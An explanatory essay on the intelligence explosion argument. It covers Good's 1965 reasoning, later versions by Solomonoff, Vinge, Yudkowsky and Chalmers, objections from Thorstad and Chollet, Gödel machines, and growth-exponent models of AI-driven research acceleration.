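# The intelligence explosion argument: does AI that improves AI lead to runaway progress?

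## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI-driven improvements to AI make further improvements come faster and faster. The standard form of the argument for expecting one comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. For decades it was mostly a subject for philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers, but it is now also a practical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The leading companies also aim to automate AI research itself.

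### Good's argument of 1965

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes four steps:

1. People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which this machine surpasses people.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better machine than itself, since people designed it.
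4. The new machine is better at design too, so it can design a better one again, and the process repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's famous paragraph only implies the repetition in the fourth step. Good states it explicitly in the summary of his own paper, where he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones.

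The word "unquestionably" goes further than these steps allow. They establish that each machine is better than the last. They leave open how much better, and how long each step takes. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 1.5, and every later machine adds half as much as the one before: 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each machine in this series designs a better one, exactly as Good described, and none of them ever reaches 2. Or suppose the gains stay the same size but each takes twice as long to find. Again every step succeeds, and progress slows to a crawl. So the argument needs a further premise, which Good left unstated:

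5. Each improvement is not so much harder to find than the last that the gains fade.

The philosopher David Chalmers later called a version of this the proportionality thesis, and much of the dispute since has been about whether it is true.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an explosion would "clearly occur". Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, though he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed, and guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978. By "explosive" he meant only that science would advance far faster than ever before. A ceiling would limit how far machines could go. An editor's note at the end of the same essay raises a separate issue, the difficulty of each step.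 Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

### What later writers added

Solomonoff (1985), a researcher on machine induction, quantified the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He imagined a machine about as capable as a human computer scientist, then ten thousand copies, enough to match the whole research community. The price of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that with twice as many researchers, it would halve in two years, the savings would buy more machines, and the halving time would shrink again. With $100 million worth of machines at the start and $10 million in spending each year, the equations reached infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead predicted at least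 hundredfold growth over the same period.

Cheaper copies are enough to start this loop, whereas Good's version depends on a single machine being cleverer than a person. Solomonoff treated self-improvement as a separate milestone and noted that there had been little progress towards it. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had done well in several problem areas, but Lenat had not got it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

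Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, placed the turning point at the arrival of any greater-than-human intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to it: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biology. Such minds would make progress much faster, and would create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He also wrote that the runaway would never begin if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, because hardware performance would then level off.

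Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the unstated premise his main subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). For him, the key issue is the return on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement one improvement in thinking makes possible. He illustrated it with nuclear fission, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Yudkowsky called the equivalent in AI a "fizzle", and the reason to expect one is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", steady compounding like the world economy's growth over decades. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion. The main argument for an explosion is that humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger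 or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

Yudkowsky warned against treating the comparison as an argument by analogy, but it does show that the speed of growth depends on how long each trip round the loop takes, as well as on the return from each trip. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ord calls the length of each trip the *generation time*, which for AI is the time from one system to the successor it helps to build.

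"Singularity" has several meanings. Vinge used it for a point beyond which existing models of the future no longer apply, and traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. In a post for MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas then in circulation: technology accelerates along smooth curves, so people can predict when milestones will arrive; the world becomes unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist; and intelligence feeds back on itself. Mild versions of these ideas are compatible, but strong versions conflict, because nobody can use a smooth curve to date milestones in an unpredictable future. Ord uses the word in its mathematical sense, for a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a finite date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do so.

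### Three claims that often run together

The weakest claim is that AI helps to build AI. Ord calls this *recursive self-improvement*, using the term broadly to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out. This loop need not make progress any faster. A company whose AI writes most of its code has such a loop, even if its next model takes just as long to arrive because everyone is waiting for a training run to finish.

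A stronger claim is that AI assistance speeds up progress. Suppose a company needs twelve months for each advance of a given size, and AI assistance cuts this to six months for every advance from then on. The pace of progress doubles once and then stays constant.

Runaway progress requires each step in capability to arrive faster than the last, for example after six months, then three months, then six weeks. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define accelerating progress this way in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, and point out that a loop can produce an initial speed-up but be too weak to sustain it.

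Writers differ on what counts as an "explosion". Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. Davidson and colleagues also count a single large jump in pace, even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether an explosion had happened. The stricter meaning, in which improvement keeps getting faster, is closer to Good's chain of machines.

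News coverage tends to merge these ideas. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, an Axios article on the paper by Chan and colleagues, Olson (2026) explained recursive self-improvement as the point at which "AI systems improve themselves rapidly", which makes speed part of the definition. Olson also wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, where Chan and colleagues wrote "could", though the article later reports their view that the outcome is far from certain.

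### How a current model is made

A current AI model is essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A *learning procedure* sets the weights. It consists of an architecture (the shape of the formula), a training objective (what counts as an error), an optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and a choice of data.

Most of the model's general knowledge comes from pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment slightly more likely, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The *loss* is the average penalty for poor predictions, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct fragment. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, 0.69 for one half and zero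 for certainty, so lower is better. *Pretraining loss* is the loss on text the model has not seen, measured before any later stage of training.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programs, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Chan and colleagues credit this trial and error, along with machine-written data, for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Then comes deployment, when the company runs the finished model for customers and for its own staff. The weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Meanwhile researchers try out ideas in smaller experiments, settle on a new learning procedure and train a successor. Data, researchers and AI assistance enter this cycle at different points:

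| Stage | Data | Researchers | AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Results of small trial runs | Choose ideas and judge the results | Writes code, runs trials, suggests ideas |
| Pretraining | Internet text, code, machine-written text | Choose the mix of data and oversee the run | Filters data and writes new text |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, demonstrations, the model's own attempts | Design tasks and scoring rules | Generates tasks and grades attempts |
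| Deployment | Records of use and feedback from users | Decide what to collect and what to change | The new model starts work on its successor |

A deployed model can feed back into AI development through two loops. In the first, the model does research work. In the second, the *data loop*, a better product attracts more use, which produces data that improves the product. More data can improve a model without changing its learning procedure, whereas *learning to learn*, or meta-learning, improves the procedure so that the same data and computation yield a better model.

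All of this uses *compute*, meaning computation or the chips that perform it. Training compute is used to make a model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's model with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.

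Efficiency matters to the argument because AI systems that do research run on chips, and halving the computation each copy needs doubles the number of copies the same chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The current argument therefore focuses on a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

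Software also has the shortest generation time. Davidson and colleagues put the main delay at about three months, the length of a large training run. Adjusting an existing model takes much less time. A loop through better chip designs adds many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then produce chips in quantity. A loop through more chip factories takes years. These slower loops could still drive an explosion if the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

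### What the evidence has to settle

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could make the gains fade: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as training runs that simply take time. Together with the distinctions above, they leave these questions for the evidence:

- Does an explosion require a system that improves its own learning procedure, or is it enough for AI to do more and more of the research?
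- When a company pools data from many users, does the resulting improvement bring in enough new use and data to keep the loop going, or does each round add less?
- If research effort doubles, does the efficiency of AI software more than double in return?
- As AI takes over more of the work, which shortage bites first: compute for experiments, useful data, human judgement or time?
- How large is *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a researcher gets done in a given time?
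- Does that uplift carry through to faster progress in the models themselves, as measured by pretraining loss or by a *capability index*, a single score built from many benchmarks?

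## Whether an explosion requires a system to improve its own learning

Good's argument needs machines that design better machines. It leaves open whether any of them has to change the way it learns, and "self-improvement" can mean at least three different things:

- (a) *Scaling*: a fixed learning procedure gets more data or more compute.
- (b) *AI engineering*: AI systems improve the learning procedure of their successor.
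- (c) *Self-rewriting*: a running system changes its own learning procedure.

### One coin, three kinds of improvement

Suppose a program that predicts coin tosses starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The rule gives one half before any tosses, and would give five sixths after four heads in a row. But this coin repeats heads, tails, tails for ever. Yudkowsky used the same rule and pattern to compare more and less general learners in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers a sceptical essay by the AI researcher François Chollet.

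Scaling gives the program more tosses. After 300 tosses, the rule puts the probability of heads at 101/302, almost exactly a third. That is the right proportion, but the loss is still 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 from blind guessing. Three million more tosses would leave the loss at 0.64, because the rule keeps no record of their order. Pooling tosses from a thousand observers would only bring the loss to 0.64 sooner.

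In the engineering case, an AI system studies the record, finds that order matters, and writes a successor that learns better from the same data by keeping separate counts for each pair of preceding tosses. Each pair that occurs has come up about 100 times, so the successor gives the correct next toss a probability of about 101/102, and its loss is 0.01.

In the self-rewriting case, the original program includes a routine that tests longer memories on past tosses and installs whichever works best. It arrives at the same two-toss memory and the same loss of 0.01. It then stops improving because there is almost nothing left to learn about this coin. If the coin instead landed heads only on prime-numbered tosses, the program would never find the rule, because it only tries longer memories. A more thorough self-rewriting program could change that routine too.

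The engineer in this example is no better at engineering afterwards. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish the thing that changes from the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies the changes. They write one round as X′ = I(X; Φ), where the improver I uses feedback Φ to turn X into X′. An improver that never changes can still produce a long run of better X's. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) applies a similar test to published systems, checking whether the changed part includes the system that runs the loop or only a separate target. An AI company passes this test if each new model takes over research work from the old one.

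Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than Ord, only for loops of this kind. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky originally used it for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on a task.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a self-rewriting machine that starts with one program for dealing with the world and another that searches for mathematical proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. It cannot change a few items under hardware control, such as the clock.

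The machine also stores a set of axioms. They describe its hardware, its starting software, the costs and rewards of its actions, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible replacement programs and tries to prove, for one of them, that

*utility of switching now > utility of carrying on searching*.

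The machine switches to a new program once it proves that switching now is better than continuing to search, even counting the better programs it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is the best available, given the axioms, and that the machine can't get stuck by taking a small gain that rules out a larger one. The proof also covers the switch's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate supervisor for its self-improvement.

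The machine must ignore even real improvements if it can't prove them, and the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The coin example illustrates a more ordinary difficulty. If the axioms treat every sequence of tosses as equally likely, then past tosses carry no information about the next one, and no proof can show that remembering them will help. If the axioms make repeating patterns more likely, a proof may exist. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which requires few resources and saves time over a long life. A new learning method is much harder to justify this way, because its value depends on data that have not arrived yet, and nobody has axioms that describe the text of the internet well enough for such a proof.

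The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher favours short proof-writing programs, and the time it may need to reach a given one grows with the number of programs of that length. With ten possible instructions, there are 10²⁰ programs of only 20 instructions. The theory treats this number as a constant factor in the search time because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite helps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, noted that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine. Researchers have since built self-modifying programs, but these mostly rely on trial runs instead of proofs.

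### Self-rewriting is neither sufficient nor necessary

Even a working Gödel machine need not cause an intelligence explosion. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that any switch the machine makes is worth making, but not that the machine will find one or that the tenth gain will be as large as the first. The coin program is a small example, since it rewrote its own learning and then ran out of things to improve.

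Ord considers a case closer to current practice, in which a fixed AI model repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software that usually surrounds a model and gives it instructions, tools and memory. Each redesign might take seconds. Ord expects some gains but thinks a take-off is very unlikely unless the model itself changes, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research.

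An explosion also doesn't require a system to rewrite itself. The engineer and the self-rewriting program ended up with the same coin predictor, and Good's chain works equally well if each machine builds its successor from scratch. Self-rewriting could still affect the speed of an explosion, since an edit to a running system might take effect immediately, while training a successor may take months.

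Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that starts such a chain, had moved some way from that idea by 2017. His reply for MIRI treats self-improvement as one part of the wider question of how capability grows with resources and further optimisation. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and played Go far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. This was scaling, because the program generated its own data while using a learning procedure that people had fixed in advance. But its skill at Go didn't help anyone design the next program. Scaling can produce a huge jump in ability, but the jump contributes to a feedback loop only if the new ability is useful for building AI or paying for more of it.

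### Copies of an unchanged mind

AI workers could also become more numerous without becoming cleverer, as in Solomonoff's loop. Ord calls this a *labour explosion*. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI researcher run on a fixed set of chips, and after a year they find a way to run each copy on half the computation. The same chips can now run 2,000 copies. If the next halving takes the same total effort, they find it in six months, and the one after that in three. If each halving takes twice the effort of the last, they keep finding one every year. If each takes four times the effort of the last, it takes twice as long to find.

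Cheaper copies can therefore be enough for an explosion, as long as the next saving isn't too much harder to find. The same condition applies to cleverer machines. So doubting that AI can become much smarter than its designers is not enough to refute the argument.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a dramatic version of this result without any self-improvement, by modelling an economy in which computers run emulations, minds scanned from human brains, that can do any human job. As Yudkowsky summarises it, the world economy would double in between a month and a year, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. No one in the model is smarter than an existing human. If growth settled at one doubling a month, it would be steady, so this would count as an explosion only in the looser sense of a very large jump in pace.

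Chalmers points out that emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it smarter, so emulation alone won't produce intelligence above human level. But fast or numerous emulations might discover another method that would.

A labour explosion would fail if some necessary step in AI research were beyond the original mind, however many copies worked on it. History gives some reason to doubt that such a step exists. In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says that people in 1517 could not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they did not know how pressure relates to temperature. Human brains have changed little since then, so accumulated knowledge made the difference. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar in kind but much larger, and it seems safe to say that more chimpanzees would not close it.

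### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful philosophical form. AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

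Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of motive or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to stop the process.

Step 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies because developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Either engineering or scaling would be enough, so no system has to rewrite itself.

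Step 3 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times better than the starting point. But if each gain is half the last, progress levels off. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

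He also weakened the premise to make it easier to defend. It only has to hold for one class of systems, and for enough generations to reach the target. It can also concern any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming skill, instead of intelligence. Other abilities then rise too if they correlate with that one, or if better programmers can build systems that have them. This avoids the objection that no single thing deserves the name "intelligence", but it raises a new question about how closely the abilities correlate.

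Chalmers offers thin evidence for proportionality. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that increase the next system's intelligence by more than 10%. He also compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person could design "nothing of importance".

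Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises three objections to this example. It is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. It also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. And Turing's achievements might just as well show that the difference in design skill was large. Thorstad is right on all three points. The Turing comparison gives no reason to expect proportional returns at the twentieth generation, which leaves the premise unsupported but doesn't show that it is false.

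Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* offers another kind of support. It first describes how the self-improvement loop could stall. Suppose the return on thought grows only as the logarithm of the amount invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of thought in itself gains 6.908 units. If it then reinvests all 1,006.908 units, it gains 6.915, less than a hundredth of a unit more than in the first round.

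He counters this with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in brainpower seems not to have required exponentially more natural selection. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence that intelligence in general does not get steeply harder to improve, but natural selection over millions of years is a poor guide to how soon engineers will run out of good ideas about neural networks.

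The investments in better thinking that Yudkowsky considers include more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms. Only better algorithms change how a system learns, so his case, like Chalmers's, doesn't depend on a system rewriting itself.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad also disputes the growth premise. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry kept adding money and researchers while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather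 than from who works on them.

This objection is serious, but the chip example also suggests a reply. Chip progress stayed steady because inputs grew fast enough to make up for falling productivity. In the AI loop, progress itself supplies more researchers. Whether it supplies them fast enough has to be measured, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The objection therefore defeats the claim that an explosion is certain, but doesn't settle whether one will happen.

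Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. For AI research, the slow tenth might be building chip factories or waiting for experiments. Such a bottleneck would rule out runaway growth while it lasts. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one, and many people would call that an explosion.

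Thorstad's last major objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord shows why the choice of scale matters. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so linear progress in rating points is exponential progress in odds. Neither scale measures how much AI research a better system gets done, which is the quantity that matters for the argument. The objection therefore doesn't prove diminishing returns, but defenders of the argument also lack a neutral scale to support their case.

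Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Accelerating trends often end early. For example, one well-known model from 1960 projected that world population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad makes a good case that claims of such sustained acceleration need strong evidence, but the claim that growth will accelerate for a shorter time and level off after a few large steps needs less.

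### Intelligence outside the brain

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet questions whether there is a general problem-solving ability that could grow explosively. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that intelligence is specialized, with an octopus suited to the life of an octopus and a human to the life of a human.

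The reply on MIRI's behalf is convincing. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including ones where the past is no guide to the future. In the actual world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably land heads again. Laplace's rule does well on any biased coin and loses very little on a fair one, and a learner that also spots repeating patterns does well on more coins still. Some learners are therefore more general than others in the sense that matters. Besides, Chalmers's version of the argument requires only the ability to design better designers.

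Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. In his summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of that intelligence lies in civilisation. He adds that children who grow up without human culture never develop human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that evolution had no reason to produce brains that work without culture, because human children have always grown up around other people. The failure of children raised without culture is therefore weak evidence about what an engineer could build.

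That answers the point about the children, but not Chollet's wider point. An AI researcher depends on chips, data and experiments, and becoming more intelligent doesn't automatically give it more of them. Chollet's argument is then, like Thorstad's, a claim about bottlenecks, and its importance depends on how much AI research can be done entirely on computers.

In his best-known comparison, Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing at a linear pace, as scientific achievement does, according to Mind Matters (2018). Scientific discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries, yet centuries of this feedback loop have not produced runaway progress. This is good evidence that a loop alone is not enough to cause an explosion, and it counts directly against Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

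The comparison with science is weaker as a forecast for AI, because a discovery in AI research can enlarge the workforce that made it, which is a tighter feedback loop than science has ever had. A new microscope helps biologists, but it does not double their number or improve their brains. Training a scientist takes more than two decades, while copying a program takes minutes.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a closely related question in a debate that began in late 2008. Hanson attributed most of a mind's power to its accumulated content, meaning the facts, skills and tools it can draw on. Yudkowsky gave far more weight to architecture, the basic design that does the learning. If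 Hanson is right, redesigning a system gains little, because the new system still needs all that content, which comes from a whole economy of people and firms.

Current models provide evidence for both sides. Much of their knowledge comes from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect. But a better learning procedure gets more out of the same writing, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players without learning from records of their games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, however, which makes it especially easy for a program to produce its own content.

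Hanson objects to the idea that one system could race ahead of the world by improving its own design. His objection is a good reason to doubt that a single program in a laboratory could do so without outside knowledge. It is a much weaker reason to doubt fast growth across many systems, which his own model of emulated workers predicts.

### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that a "swarm" of AI agents typically consists of many instances of one trained model. If such a system learns only from itself, he expects something like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with each pass distorting the sound further. Improvement needs varied input and some signal from outside the system. Salvaggio draws on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which describes every self-improvement loop as a claim that "some signal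 can substitute for human judgment". The quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve the system.

In the coin example, suppose the original predictor, which has learned only that a third of tosses are heads, generates a million tosses to train a successor. These tosses come out in random order, so the data no longer contain the pattern of heads, tails, tails, and no successor can recover it from them, however well it learns. Checking against real tosses removes this problem.

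So the important distinction is whether a loop has an independent check. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, calls a loop closed to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. Removing humans from a loop doesn't by itself close it. A program that plays Go against itself has no human teacher, but the rules of the game still provide an independent check because they determine which side won.

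AI developers can run checks of this kind, such as measuring a new model's loss on text it has never seen, running the code it writes, or having a computer verify its proofs. Salvaggio's objection therefore holds for a sealed system that evaluates its own work, but mostly does not apply to AI engineering that uses real experiments.

The argument is stronger where answers can't be checked automatically. Salvaggio argues that progress on tasks with automatically verifiable answers, such as coding and mathematics, doesn't imply progress in the other abilities self-improvement would need. Choosing a research direction is one example. Developers are already trying to improve the evaluators as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes systems that write their own marking criteria and others that assess the evaluators. But evaluators also need outcomes to check their judgments against,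 and it may take years to find out whether a line of research succeeds.

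## The mathematics of compounding improvement

Two effects pull against each other in the improvement loop. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Most growth models of an intelligence explosion combine the two in one equation:

*dA/dt = kA^p*

A is the level of AI technology, usually its efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the starting pace. The *growth exponent* p determines how much the speed changes as A grows. It is 1 if doubling A doubles the speed, and above 1 if doubling A more than doubles the speed.

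### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year. With p = 1, A doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.93 years and each later one is about 13% shorter. With p = 0.8, the first takes 1.07 years and each later one is about 15% longer. The paths soon separate:

| | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
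| First doubling | 1.07 years | 1 year | 0.93 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.7 years | 1 year | 0.27 years |
| A after five years | 14 | 32 | 368 |
| Time until A reaches 1,024 | 21.6 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |

With p = 1.2, the first four doubling times are 0.93, 0.81, 0.71 and 0.62 years. Because each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, infinitely many of them take only 7.2 years in total. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that date, also called a singularity. For any p above 1, the singularity arrives after 1/((p − 1)k) years. The date is very sensitive to p near the threshold. It is 72 years away with p = 1.02 and never comes with p = 0.98.

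As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity only means that the model breaks down before that date. The model can still be useful. Ord compares it with exponential growth, which fits the start of many processes that later level off. An equation with an asymptote could likewise fit AI progress well over a large range of capabilities and then fail near some upper limit.

When p is below 1, A still grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. So the equation can't describe a chain of machines that keep improving forever but never pass some fixed level. Ord points out that this would require another term that starts small and eventually cancels the gains.

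### Deriving the exponent from a model of research

The exponent has a more concrete meaning in a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)*

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers working at once get only 1.62 times as much done. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a fixed workforce can achieve by 29%.

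If the workforce stays constant, p is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so sustaining exponential growth requires the number of human researchers to keep rising. This fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while the economic growth rate stayed roughly constant.

AI changes the result because progress in software enlarges the workforce. Suppose AI systems do all the research. Research labour is then the compute that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

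*dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)*

If compute is constant, δC^λ is just the k of the simpler equation, and

*p = 1 + λ − β*.

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers, who get 1.62 times as much done. But new ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Growth is therefore 1.62 × 0.71 = 1.15 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8, the factor for harder ideas is 0.54, and growth slows by 13%.

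A one-time increase in compute raises k but doesn't change p. In the example with p = 1.2, doubling the number of chips would bring the asymptote forward from 7.2 years to 4.4. Diverting a constant share of the AI workforce lowers k. If a company always assigned half its AI researchers to safety work, the asymptote would still occur, but at 11.7 years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the diverted share has to keep growing to bring p down to 1. In their example, with parameters that give p = 1.39, the required share is 47% when A has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold.

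### Two quantities called r

Since p = 1 + λ − β, the exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when λ/β > 1. This ratio is the *returns to research*, r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Dividing Jones's equation by A shows why the two definitions agree. The percentage growth rate of software, A, is then δL^λ A^(−β). If research effort, L, doubles every year and this growth rate stays steady, A^β must rise as fast as L^λ, which doubles λ times a year. So A doubles λ/β times a year. After a while, cumulative effort also doubles once a year, so software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

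Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, while Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, as do Chan and colleagues. The threshold is 1 in both notations, so the difference is easy to miss, but other values of r mean different things. In Ord's notation, r = 0.5 means that A grows with the square of time. In Eth and Davidson's, if there is no duplication of effort, r = 0.5 makes p zero, so A grows linearly.

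λ/β also doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. Li and colleagues give the conversion p − 1 = β(r − 1). With r = 1.4 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2 and the asymptote in the running example is 7.2 years away. If β is 0.1 instead, p is 1.04 and the asymptote is 36 years away. An estimate of r can therefore show whether growth would accelerate, but estimating when also requires β and the starting pace.

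The starting pace matters even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that has just automated all AI research and doubles its software in the first month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software has improved about thirtyfold in ten months. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures leave out duplication, which would bring both paths closer to steady exponential growth.

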